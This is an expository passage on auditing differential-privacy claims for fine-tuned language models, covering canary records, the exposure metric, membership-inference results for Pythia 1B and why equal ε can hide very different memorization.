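Auditors can test a privacy claim with much less effort by planting canaries, which are invented records that contain a made-up secret. The developer adds some of them to the training data and keeps others out. If the finished model assigns higher probability to the planted secrets than to the ones kept out, it has leaked something about its data. The auditor wrote the canaries, so they don't need to read any real records.

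Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, measure such leaks by exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

If a planted secret is one of 256 candidates, its exposure is 8 when the model ranks it first and 1 when it ranks 128th.

A leak can disprove a privacy claim, because the e^ε limit on membership tests applies to canaries too. Suppose a developer claims ε = 1, and the auditor correctly identifies 30% of the planted canaries while wrongly flagging 2% of those that were not planted. The ratio is 15, so if δ is negligible and there are enough canaries to rule out chance, ε must be at least ln 15, or about 2.7, and the developer's claim is false.

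Finding no leak proves much less, because a better test might have found one. Shamsabadi and colleagues cite a case where the best test implied an ε of only 1.6, although the theoretical limit was 8. More fundamentally, *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that a dishonest developer can build a training algorithm that passes every black-box test and still reveals its training data to anyone with a secret key.

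Marek and colleagues also ran membership tests on the billion-parameter model Pythia 1B after fine-tuning it on six datasets with four methods. Their strong test compares the model with a second one trained on similar data, while the weak test compares it only with the original pretrained model. The table shows the average AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Fine-tuning data | Without DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
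|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Similar to the pretraining data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Strong | Different from the pretraining data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Weak | Similar to the pretraining data | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Weak | Different from the pretraining data | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

An auditor without any similar data would have to use something like the weak test, which performed close to random guessing even at ε = 8. So leakage tests don't fully replace access to the data.

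Marek and colleagues conclude that private fine-tuning leaks more when the new data resemble the pretraining data, but the evidence is mixed. Only two of the six datasets clearly differed from the pretraining data. One, a set of chat dialogues, averaged 0.78 in the strong test at ε = 8, the same as the similar datasets. The other, a set of German Wikipedia articles, accounts for the lower average of the two differing datasets.

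The strong test's average AUCs at ε = 0.1, 0.61 and 0.64, are also suspiciously high. If the training records and the comparison records are otherwise alike, DP limits the expected AUC to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is about 0.52 at this budget. Permitted leakage alone can't explain the higher averages. The records may have differed in some other way, or the private training may have had a bug. An auditor who saw such scores would need to find out which before accusing the developer.

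An auditor can't tell from ε alone, even if it is correct, how much a model has memorized. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on profiles of invented authors, using many combinations of batch size, learning rate and number of steps. They adjusted the noise to give every run the same ε and kept only models that had learned the task well. At ε = 8, some of these models revealed more than 80% of the authors' genres when asked, while others revealed few. (The dataset contained several paraphrases of each profile, so the guarantee for each author was weaker than ε = 8.) Larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates were all associated with more memorization.

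Two models with the same ε may have retained very different amounts from the same few examples, so an auditor can't tell from ε whether a rare safety behavior survived. Canaries could help here too. The developer could plant 50 examples of a harmless invented rule, such as always giving a fictional clinic's opening hours when someone mentions it, and the auditor could then check whether the model follows the rule.
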